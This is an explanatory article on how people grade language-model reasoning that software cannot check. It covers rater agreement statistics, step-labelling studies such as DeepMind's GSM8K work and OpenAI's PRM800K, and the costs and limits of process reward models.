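# Human evaluation of language model reasoning that cannot be graded automatically

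## Why free-form reasoning is hard to grade

A language model is a program that, after training on a very large body of text, continues or answers the text it receives. Current models usually write out some working, called the reasoning trace, before answering a hard question. Human evaluation of reasoning means asking people to judge the trace, the answer, or both. These people range from members of the public, hired online for a few dollars, to research mathematicians. Researchers use their judgements to compare models, and developers also use them to train models.

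Most researchers prefer to grade with software, and often they can. A program can compare a number with a stored one, or run code against tests. Free-form output is harder to grade because it is text with so many acceptable versions that no single stored answer can match them all. Examples include proofs, explanations, diagnoses, research proposals and the working behind a numerical answer. A school problem illustrates the last of these. A bakery bakes 7 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30 rolls. How many remain?

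| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 7 × 12 = 84 | 7 × 12 = 74 |
| Step 2 | 84 − 30 = 54 | 74 − 30 = 54 |

The multiplication in Solution B comes out ten too low, and the error in the subtraction adds the ten back. Final-answer checking compares only the last line with a gold answer, a reference answer that people prepared and the grader treats as correct. It passes both solutions because both end in 54. The two wrong steps in B are trace errors, the term used here for wrong steps in a solution whose final answer is right.

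Errors that cancel out are only one way to reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and attaching a minus sign because the question has negatives in it. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is +3. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and then writes the right answer, x = 73, on the next line. Correct answers can also come from memorisation or lucky guesses, according to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which reports reasoning errors behind 24 of the 154 correct answers in its set of physics solutions.

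### What automatic grading misses

The oldest automatic method counts shared words. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) traces BLEU (2002) to machine translation and ROUGE (2004) to summarisation. Both score a text by the short sequences of words it shares with a human-written reference. If solution A is the reference, it has eight pairs of neighbouring symbols within its two lines, and six of them recur in solution B, which is wrong. A third solution works in trays: 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, then 7 − 2.5 = 4.5, then 4.5 × 12 = 54. It is sound but shares only three pairs, so it scores lower than B. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that such metrics compare whole texts and were never meant to assess single steps.

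Newer metrics represent the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and measure how close the two lists are. This helps with paraphrase, but Oliva and colleagues note that a sentence and its negation can have similar lists, and in a proof a "not" may determine whether a step is correct. Even on short factual answers, the choice of metric matters a good deal. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, point out that exact matching rejects "atomic bomb" where the reference has "nuclear weapon". When they scored one model's answers to one set of questions, a lenient form of exact matching passed 42.3% of the answers and a meaning-based metric passed 63.0%.

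Final-answer checking also rejects right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. A checker may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. The checkers missed more right answers from stronger models, whose answers to harder questions take more varied forms. The gold answer can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

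A model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, can read a paraphrase, follow an unfamiliar method and comment on a single line. However, it relies heavily on the final answer. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions to a slightly wrong value and left the final answer alone. Three model judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. The two larger judges became strict only when the final answer was wrong.

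*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested flaws that are harder to excuse than a stray digit in a long trace, which a tolerant human marker might also let go. The researchers shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, dropped a premise from the question, or had a model write a circular argument, always keeping the original answer. Recent frontier models rated between 17% and 48% of these solutions as flawless. One circular solution used an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to claim that a collection must contain 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the writer with an equation that appears nowhere in the text.

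The 195 adults whom Sun and colleagues recruited also struggled. They graded 74.5% of such solutions correctly, and their accuracy was close to chance on the ones with a missing step. The best model reached 83.4% on a mix that included harder problems than the people saw, so the study is weak evidence that people in general grade better than the best models. It does show that grading ability was closer to solving ability in people than in models. The people graded flawed solutions only about six points worse than they solved problems, while the models solved nearly everything but missed flaws in work far below their own level.

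An experiment by Yeadon and colleagues suggests why. They gave eight model judges the gold answer and told them it was correct. Among faulty traces that ended in a wrong answer, the share the judges caught rose by 0.299. Among those that ended in a right answer, it did not rise, though this estimate is rough because there were only 24 such traces. The researchers then gave seven of the judges the wrong-answer traces with the reasoning unchanged, but presented each trace's own wrong conclusion as the certified answer. The share of traces that the judges flagged fell by 0.659.

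Formal proof checkers are the exception. Lean, the best known, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic from axioms, definitions and results already proved. But a person or a model must first write the theorem, the definitions and the entire argument in Lean's language. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports that this work has hardly begun in many areas of applied mathematics, but that since early 2026 leading models have been able to do much of the translation at a "non-trivial but manageable" cost. Medical diagnoses and research proposals cannot be translated in this way.

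Even in mathematics, automatic checking has limits. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, not whether the statement is the one somebody meant. The manual also puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends testing them against a statement that a trusted party wrote separately. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the original problem may be wrong before anyone formalises it.

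Checking a formal proof does not grade the written one either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a flawed proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write that argument in Lean. It used the correct factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. As with solution B, the check succeeded even though the written argument was wrong. People therefore still do some of the judging even after a formal check.

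### What counts as a good step

Raters, the people who judge model output, need to know what to look for in a reasoning step. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the field's confusing mix of terms into four criteria. A step is *grounded* if it is true according to the question and any evidence provided with it. It is *valid* if it contains no error, which in practice often means that it follows from the previous steps. It is *coherent* if it relies only on information the reader has already seen, and it has *utility* if it helps to reach the correct answer.

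Truth and valid inference can conflict even in the bakery problem. In solution B, the claim that 54 rolls remain is true but does not follow from 74. Had the writer subtracted correctly, they would have claimed that 44 remain, which follows from 74 but is false. In both cases, a rater who marks for truth and a rater who marks for inference will give opposite labels while following their instructions.

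A step can also be valid without being coherent. Deleting step 1 from solution A leaves the number 84 unexplained, although the subtraction is still correct and any reader could work out where 84 came from. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a line from a set of science explanations, "A part of something is present in that something", which one research team labelled necessary and another labelled unnecessary. A step can also be true but have no utility, like the remark that 7 × 30 = 210, which doesn't help find the number of rolls. Researchers often estimate a step's utility automatically, from how likely a model is to reach the gold answer if it continues from that step. This method needs no human labels, but like final-answer checking, it gives a high score to an invalid step that happens to lead to the right number.

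Published studies differ on whether an omission counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues tell annotators to mark the first false claim, and they do not count an omitted justification as an error if what follows is correct. Sun and colleagues count the removal of an essential step as a flaw, and they consider a grader wrong for giving such a solution full marks. The same trace could pass in one study and fail in the other, so their error rates cannot be compared directly.

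Raters may not use finer error categories, even though these could make grading easier. Golovneva and colleagues proposed nine, including arithmetic mistakes, missing steps, redundancy and contradiction. Yeadon and colleagues used their own scheme in a pilot, where they asked raters for the type of each error. Raters put 74.5% of their judgements into two categories, and the researchers dropped the question.

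None of the four criteria covers faithfulness, which is how well a written trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A model could write a flawless argument that had no effect on its answer.

### Where the person stands

Human-in-the-loop evaluation is any procedure in which a person's judgement sets or corrects the result. Readers learn little from the term unless they also know at which stage the person is involved.

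| The person's task | What they read | What they hand back |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling steps | A trace divided into steps | A step label for each (correct, incorrect or unclear), or the number of the first wrong step |
| Diagnosing failures | A solution that has already failed | The step that caused the failure, and the kind of mistake |
| Grading whole answers | A complete solution, often with a rubric (a written list of what earns or loses credit) | A mark |
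| Refereeing | A new result for which no gold answer exists | A verdict with reasons, usually on importance as well as correctness |
| Checking a model judge | A sample of the items that a model grades | Their own grades, to compare with the model's |

Developers can also use step labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step of a new trace is correct. Step labels are slow to produce because the rater has to read every line.

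The cost of grading depends mostly on who is qualified to do it. Sun and colleagues paid participants $10 to solve 3 school-level problems and grade 9 solutions, plus a small bonus for each correct response. The median participant took 37.8 minutes, so each item took about three minutes and cost roughly a dollar. Yeadon and colleagues used much harder physics questions, which required expert graders (raters qualified in the subject), and they did not have enough of them. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and only models had labelled the other 63 before the lead author settled the final labels.

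Having people check only a sample of a model judge's labels is a sensible way to save money. Huang and colleagues had a model label 8,000 answers and compared its labels with human ones on 1,000. With this approach, though, each human judgement supports eight labels, so a misunderstanding in the small sample carries over to all of them.

### Would another rater agree, and would they be right?

Reliability and validity are separate properties of a human judgement. A judgement is reliable if another rater would make the same one, and valid if it measures what the study set out to measure. Reliability is much easier to test, because researchers can have two raters grade the same items independently, which is called double grading, and count how often they agree.

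The raw count flatters everyone when one verdict is common. Suppose two raters each fail 10 answers out of 100, picking them at random without reading a word. They both pass a given answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They will agree on about 82 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

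Chance agreement, 0.82 here, is calculated from each rater's own pass and fail rates. If the two raters agree on 82 of 100 answers, kappa is 0. If they agree on 91, it is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and perfect agreement gives 1.

The same raw agreement can therefore give very different values of kappa. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. One calls 30% of them abnormal and the other 45%, and they agree on 85%. Chance agreement is 0.52, so kappa is 0.69. Two raters who each fail 10% of the answers and also agree on 85% would have a kappa of only 0.17.

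Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is very rare. *ragR* (2026), which presents software for assessing answers based on retrieved documents, reports that two annotators disagreed on only 1 of 30 statements but had a kappa of 0. One of them had approved all 30, so chance agreement equalled observed agreement, and kappa's numerator, the difference between the two, was zero. A low kappa on a set with almost no failures may therefore reflect the rarity of failures more than disagreement between the raters. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement on the rarer verdict alone, which for their two obstetricians is 80% on the abnormal recordings.

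Agreement between raters depends on the question they are asked as much as on the raters themselves. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 traces. Pairs of them agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43.4% on which step went wrong first. The biggest source of disagreement was how to treat a model that tries an approach and then abandons it.

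High agreement among raters does not show that their judgements are valid. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for qualities such as coherence. Each panel was consistent within itself, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 out of 1 for coherence, but the correlation between the panels was at most 0.07. A model judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' scores and at most 0.07 with the crowdworkers', so how good the judge appeared depended on which panel it was compared with. The experts had seen one another's first scores before their final round, which probably increased their agreement. The study covered summaries rather than proofs, and Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right. Still, two groups can each be reliable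 while measuring unrelated things, and a kappa computed within one group would not reveal this.

Testing whether graders' judgements are valid requires an independent way to know which reasoning is flawed. Experimenters can plant errors so that they know where the flaws are, but planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. For natural errors, researchers usually rely on adjudication, in which another person decides the cases where the first graders disagree. This gives every item a single label, but a label decided this way is only as reliable as the adjudicator. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 physics traces with a right answer but faulty reasoning, and the lead author decided the label for 16 of them.

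## Marking the first wrong step in arithmetic problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was an early large study of trace errors from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The researchers tested models on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. A program could check the answers, and people judged the steps. For each model, the researchers reported the final-answer error, which is the share of problems it got wrong, and the trace error, which is the share of its solutions with right answers that contained at least one wrong step.

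### How one mark labels every step

Raters saw the problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect", or if after it "it would no longer be possible to reach the correct solution" without undoing the step. A true but useless remark is not a major mistake under either criterion. When the final answer is right, the second criterion rarely helps, because the solution evidently reached the correct answer, so the rater has to decide whether any step contains false information.

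One of the solutions printed in the paper is for a problem about a leaking boat. Julia's boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet she rows, she rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The model correctly works out that she has 80 feet to go. It then writes that the boat takes in 2/10 = 0.2 litres for every 10 feet, which is the amount for one foot, and a rater marked this line. The model goes on to treat the 0.2 litres per foot as 0.2 litres per second, and it misplaces a decimal point to get a total of 1.6 litres. It still gives the correct final answer, 16.

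For training data, the researchers turned each mark into a label for every step. They labeled the steps before the marked one "correct", and the marked step and everything after it "incorrect". The boat solution would get five "correct" labels followed by five "incorrect" ones, even though its last step gives the right answer, 16. Each label describes the solution up to that point, so a true line can be labeled "incorrect". Raters therefore don't have to judge a step that follows validly from a false one but may itself be untrue.

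Marking the first wrong step also produces many labels from little reading. The 1,560 solutions in the final training set gave 9,856 step labels, about six per solution, though PRM800K, a later collection, has 800,000. The researchers had at first asked raters to write a corrected version of the wrong step as well, but dropped this because they could not explain the task precisely enough and had no easy way to measure agreement between two corrections.

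### Choosing the raters

Of 91 candidates, 21 qualified. The entrance test used model solutions for which three of the researchers had unanimously agreed on the first major mistake, and candidates had to mark at least three out of four correctly. This tests whether people can find clear mistakes, but it measures much less well how they handle borderline steps, because it excluded solutions on which the researchers disagreed.

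Two raters then labelled the same solutions for 20% of the training problems. Four of the 21 raters agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time. The researchers looked at the disputed cases, found that these four had usually made the error, and removed them. This reduced the labelled data by 21% and the number of problems from 675 to 530.

### What the marks revealed

The best model lowered final-answer error on GSM8K from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The older figures come from two systems from other research groups. DeepMind's raters did not grade the system with the 14.0% trace error, so some of the drop in trace error could be due to a difference between graders.

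Comparisons within the study are safer, and they show why trace error was worth measuring. One model was trained to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, and another was trained only on its own attempts that reached the right answer. Their final-answer error rates were nearly equal, at 22.3% and 23.5%, but their trace error rates were 11.4% and 19.8%.

The researchers also trained reward models to choose the best of 96 attempts at each problem. A process reward model learned from the raters' step labels. An outcome reward model learned only from whether each attempt reached the right answer, but it was a good substitute. Its predictions matched the raters' labels on 85% of steps, compared with 77% for the outcome-based labels it was trained on. The model with 3.4% trace error had learned from human-written solutions and this outcome reward model, without any of the raters' labels.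 On school arithmetic, people's step labels were needed to measure the quality of reasoning, but there is little sign that they were needed to improve it. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

### How often two raters object to the same trace

On the training data, pairs of raters gave the same verdict on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that these figures slightly overstate agreement, because they measured it on the same doubly rated problems they had used to decide which raters to remove.

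To evaluate the finished models, raters judged 200 whole traces with correct final answers from each of ten models. They agreed on 87% of these traces, only slightly below 92%, but kappa was 0.34.

Working backwards through the kappa formula explains most of the difference. On the training data, chance agreement must have been only about 0.06, because two people who point at random rarely choose the same step. On the whole traces it was about 0.80. If both raters object to the same share *f* of traces, chance agreement is *f*² + (1 − *f*)², and this comes to 0.80 when *f* is about 0.11. Each rater therefore objected to about 11% of the traces. In a set of 200, the verdicts would look like this:

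| | Rater 2 objects | Rater 2 passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 objects | 9 | 13 |
| Rater 1 passes it | 13 | 165 |

The raters agree on 174 of the 200 traces, but neither rater questioned 165 of these. At least one rater objects to 35 traces, and both object to 9 of them. When one rater objects, the other also objects 41% of the time. That is well above the 11% expected by chance, but about half the 80% that the two hypothetical obstetricians reached on abnormal recordings.

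The result changes little if one rater objects more often than the other. If one objects to 5% of traces and the other to 16%, they still both object to 24% of the traces that at least one of them objects to. The error rates published for the ten models suggest even less overlap. On average, both raters objected to 2.4% of a model's traces and at least one objected to 13.6%, so both objected to less than 20% of the traces that drew any objection.

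Uesato and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the difficulty of the judgement. A solution with a wrong answer often has a fairly clear mistake, but when the answer is right, it can be hard to tell whether any step is wrong. They had chosen the training problems from those on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so the training data contained many clear mistakes.

The rarity of errors probably matters too. Suppose that only the 9 traces in the table's first cell contain real errors, and that each rater also raises 13 false alarms among the other 191. This 7% false alarm rate would do little harm in a set where most solutions are wrong, but among right answers it makes more than half of each rater's objections mistaken. The table would be the same if all 35 flagged traces contained errors and each rater missed 13 of them, so agreement figures cannot distinguish between the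 two cases.

At least some of the objections were false alarms. The researchers printed five trace errors drawn at random from one model, including the boat problem. In another, two people catch starfish, sea horses and clownfish, and the model correctly adds up the catch to get 32. A rater marked the empty line before the final answer as the first mistake, but the researchers say they would have accepted this solution. In a third, a rater marked a line that correctly calculates the price of 60 cookies at ten cents each as $6. The line's only visible flaw is a rounding error in the model's calculator entry, more than ten decimal places along.

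### What is left of the 3.4%

Each trace error rate in the study is an average over raters. The researchers also published the rate if both raters must find an error and the rate if one rater is enough.

| The model learned from | Method of choosing its answer | Final-answer error | Trace error | Both raters object | At least one objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer attempts | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
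| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Its own right-answer attempts | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
| Its own attempts, picked by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then its own attempts, picked by a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% |
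| Human-written solutions, then its own attempts, picked by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

For the best model, in the last row, the rate of trace errors among right answers ranges from 0.0% to 6.8%, depending on the rule. Raters objected to about 14 of its 200 traces, and in every case the other rater passed the trace.

The models in the bottom three rows cannot be ranked, because their average rates differ by less than one trace in 200 and their order changes with the rule. The last model comes first if both raters must object, and the one trained only on human-written solutions comes first if a single objection is enough. One of the study's main findings also depends on the rule. Uesato and colleagues report that trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when a model learned from attempts picked by a reward model instead of from all its attempts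 with right answers. This improvement disappears if both raters must object, which gives rates of 2.1% and 2.6%.

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is more reliable. The model in the first row has the highest trace error under either rule, and its lower figure, 7.9%, exceeds the upper figures of the last three models. Double grading was good enough to distinguish poor reasoning from good, but not to compare models that all reason fairly well.

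### Wrong reasoning behind right answers in newer models

GSM8K is easy by current standards, and reasoning errors are more common on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), raters with doctoral-level mathematical expertise also marked the earliest error in solutions from open models of the time. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those for GSM8K contained an error, compared with 18.8%, 32.2% and 51.8% for three increasingly difficult sets of competition problems.

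Raters also found it harder to agree there. Zheng and colleagues added raters, up to five per solution, until three gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three did. Even among the faulty GSM8K solutions they kept, the first three raters were unanimous on only 66.7%, and on the hardest set this fell to 47.8%. Mistakes in school arithmetic may therefore be less clear-cut than DeepMind's 92% suggests. The 51.8% covers only solutions on which three raters agreed, whereas Uesato and colleagues published their disagreements as a range.

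How raters treat omissions can also affect the results. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let raters overlook minor slips that did not affect the answer, but told them to fail any solution that omitted essential steps. Under these rules, a general model with 70 billion parameters had a higher rate of false positives than a specialised mathematical model with 1.5 billion, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors. The models might have ranked differently if raters had been told to overlook omissions and fail solutions with minor slips.

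Many of the errors that current models make on the way to right answers are calculation mistakes. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), since extended to models from 2026, uses a program that recalculates the arithmetic shown in solutions to engineering problems. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored close to 99% on final answers, but the program flagged a calculation in 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's right answers and 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. The highest rate among the eleven models was 23.2%, for an older Qwen model that shows about twice as many calculations per solution as Claude Sonnet 5 and so has more chances to make a mistake. Experts reviewed 189 of the program's flags and confirmed 171.

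A program of this kind cannot detect a misapplied rule, so Gull and colleagues also had 15 experts label every step of 300 solutions from five other models. The experts found 178 wrong steps in solutions with right answers, and 175 of these were calculation slips. Three experts read each solution, and their agreement on steps was high, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.781. That figure includes solutions with wrong answers, so it does not show that experts agree on the cases that divided DeepMind's raters. The experts also judged whether the reasoning in each solution was sound overall. Whether the final answer was right predicted this judgment almost perfectly, so the judgment added very little to final-answer checking.

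Few of these errors undermine the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues examined how each error affected the argument in the physics traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 24 of 154 right answers had an error behind them. Eight errors were in an approach that the model repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that happened not to change the requested answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, about a violin with a mute on its bridge, the model had to determine which way a resonance frequency moves, but it argued that an amplitude goes down. The frequency also goes down, so the answer was right. The error rate among right answers is 16% if every false step counts, but about 1% if only failures of the main argument count.

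*ReasoningFlow (2026)* supports the same conclusion for the long traces of models that reason before answering. In competition mathematics, about 89% of the wrong steps in traces from DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, were not used to derive the final answer. Language models labelled the steps in this case, and two different models gave nearly identical figures.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* collected 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning, then tested larger models from 2025 on them. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen to provoke unsound reasoning, so these rates would be too high for mathematics in general.

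Memory may be part of the explanation. When the researchers made the small model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems on which it had earlier jumped to the answer without a derivation, compared with 63% of the problems on which its reasoning had failed in other ways.

Fourteen mathematicians read the traces of 29 attempts by o3-mini-high at FrontierMath for the research organisation Epoch AI, and saw a more respectable kind of shortcut. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. Thirteen attempts were right, but in a substantial minority of those the model had skipped part of the intended reasoning. In one case it guessed a correct general statement and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove the statement, which is a reasonable way to find a number but would not pass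 as a proof.

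## Labelling 800,000 reasoning steps

The DeepMind researchers had fewer than 10,000 step labels and found little evidence that they improved a model's answers to school arithmetic problems. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues tried again in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. They took the problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions whose final answers a program can check. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line.

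The resulting collection, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The raters produced 1,085,590 labels in all, but the researchers left about a quarter out of training because those labels came from quality checks or from solutions that a rater could not finish.

### What the labels meant

Raters gave each step a single label of positive, neutral or negative, which combined validity, utility and clarity. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate at that point, and contain only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Under the instructions, every other step was negative, even a true statement if the rater needed pencil and paper to check it or if it led straight into an obvious dead end.

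Raters had to judge for themselves where positive ended and neutral began. To find the last digit of 2^10000, for example, a model might work out 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, looking for a pattern. The first few lines are positive, but after a while further lines no longer advance the solution. The instructions let raters switch to neutral anywhere between 2^6 and 2^10.

Lightman and colleagues allowed the neutral label so that they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. They tried counting neutral steps as positive and as negative, and tried two ways of combining step scores into a score for the whole solution. These choices made little difference, with results on their 500 test problems ranging from 77.4% to 78.2%, a difference of four problems.

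Raters stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. One published record shows the model's 16-step solution to a problem about the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The rater labelled the first two steps neutral because they only restate the task and suggest a method. The third was labelled negative because it factorises 200,000 as 2^9 × 5^4, which equals 320,000. The rater also labelled four alternative versions of the third step, but none of the 13 steps after it.

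Those 13 steps would have been awkward to label. In one, the model correctly counts the factors of 5 in 20!, which is unrelated to the mistake. In the last, it concludes that the answer is 320,000, which is false but follows from the wrong factorisation. DeepMind had labelled all such steps incorrect, while OpenAI left them unlabelled. More recent work often does the same as OpenAI. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, defines its task by the first wrong step, because what counts as correct may become ambiguous after that.

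Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first mistake because they wanted to compare step labels with final-answer checking, and this rule kept the difference between them small. For a correct solution, both methods give the same information, that every step is right. For a wrong one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. The rule also limited the work of labelling, since anyone judging a solution to a problem with no checkable answer has to look for the first mistake anyway.

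### Screening the raters

Before the main phase, every rater labelled 30 screening questions for which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. Only raters who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers then mixed another 10 to 20 such problems into each round of labelling. They removed raters whose work had become too poor, and used the common mistakes to prepare training material for the others.

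Raters saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. The researchers thought the answer would help raters notice their own misunderstandings, while a worked solution might bias them towards one method.

These checks measure raters' agreement with the researchers. The paper does not report how often two raters agreed with each other on an ordinary solution, so we cannot compare their agreement with DeepMind's kappa of 0.34 on right answers. The omission matters less because most solutions in PRM800K are wrong, and DeepMind's raters agreed much better on wrong ones.

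### Showing people the convincing mistakes

The first 40,000 or so labels came from a slower procedure. Raters judged several alternatives for each next step, and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many alternatives were nearly identical, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that led nowhere. For the main phase, the researchers generated complete solutions in advance and chose which ones people would see:

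1. GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem.
2. A program checked the final answers, to identify the wrong ones.
3. The current process reward model gave each solution a score, which was its estimate of the probability that every step was correct.
4. Raters labelled the wrong-answer solutions with the highest scores.
5. The researchers retrained the process reward model on all the labels so far, and began the next round.

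There were ten rounds. If a solution has a high score but a wrong answer, the reward model must have missed at least one error, unless the program misjudged the answer. Labelling that error corrects a known weakness, whereas labelling solutions with obvious mistakes would provide little useful information.

The selection also affected what PRM800K contains. Only 13.2% of the solutions from the main phase were correct to the end, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. The dataset therefore has many examples of the first wrong step in a solution that reaches a wrong answer, but few trace errors.

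Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Human labels were too expensive to test this directly, so they used their largest process reward model in place of the raters. A small reward model first scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers then selected a set made up of 80% top-scoring solutions with wrong answers and 20% top-scoring solutions from the rest. They had the large model label this set and trained other small models on the labelled solutions.

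The saving in human work could be smaller than estimated, because the estimate counts solutions rather than hours, and a convincing error probably takes a person longer to find than an obvious one. The experiment also left out a step the researchers had used with human labels, which was to retrain the small selecting model between rounds. When they tried including it, training became unstable and the results were no better.

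### Picking one answer out of 1,860

The researchers tested the finished process reward model on 500 MATH problems kept out of training, generating 1,860 solutions to each. For each problem, a program checked the final answer of the solution that the model scored highest. That answer was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when an outcome reward model was used and 69.6% when the most common answer was taken.

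The two reward models learned from different solutions, so the first two figures don't cleanly compare step labels with outcome labels. The outcome reward model was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a training set about ten times as large as the process reward model's. For the process reward model, the researchers selected convincing solutions, mostly wrong ones. Final-answer checking also labelled some solutions with faulty reasoning as correct, which may have weakened the outcome reward model.

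The researchers therefore ran a second comparison in which small models learned from identical solutions. Some were trained on the large process reward model's labels for each step, some on its single label for each whole solution, and some on a program's check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Whole-solution labels came second, probably because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. This comparison is better evidence that knowing where an error occurs is useful, but none of its labels came directly from people.

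"Let's Verify Step by Step" also suggests why DeepMind had found so little benefit from step labels. A small number of step labels performed about as well as a much larger number of outcome labels, and step labels outperformed outcome labels as the number of step labels grew.

### What a step label costs

With *N* questions, *n* solutions to each and *m* labelled steps in each solution, the amount of work is:

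labels = *N* × *n* × *m*

hours = *N* × *n* × *m* × *t* / 3,600, where *t* is the time per label in seconds

PRM800K has about 800,000 labels, from 12,000 questions with about 6.25 solutions each and about 10.7 labels per solution. In the record for the greatest common factor problem, the rater gave seven labels in 278 seconds, or about 40 seconds each. If that pace were typical, 800,000 labels would take about 8,900 hours, roughly five years of full-time work for one person. Including the labels that the researchers left out of training would bring the total to about 12,000 hours, and grading everything twice would double that.

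Stopping at the first mistake reduces *m*, and choosing solutions well reduces *n*. The time per label depends mainly on how hard the mathematics is. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts spent over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, labelling 1,860 steps in solutions to recent olympiad problems. At that rate, about 16 minutes per step, a collection the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours.

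### Judging a step by where it leads

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to label steps without raters. They define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate this, they cut a solution off after the step, have a language model finish it eight times, and compare the eight answers with the known correct one. Their "hard" rule counts the step as good if at least one continuation gets the right answer, and their "soft" rule scores it by the share that do, so three out of eight gives 0.375.

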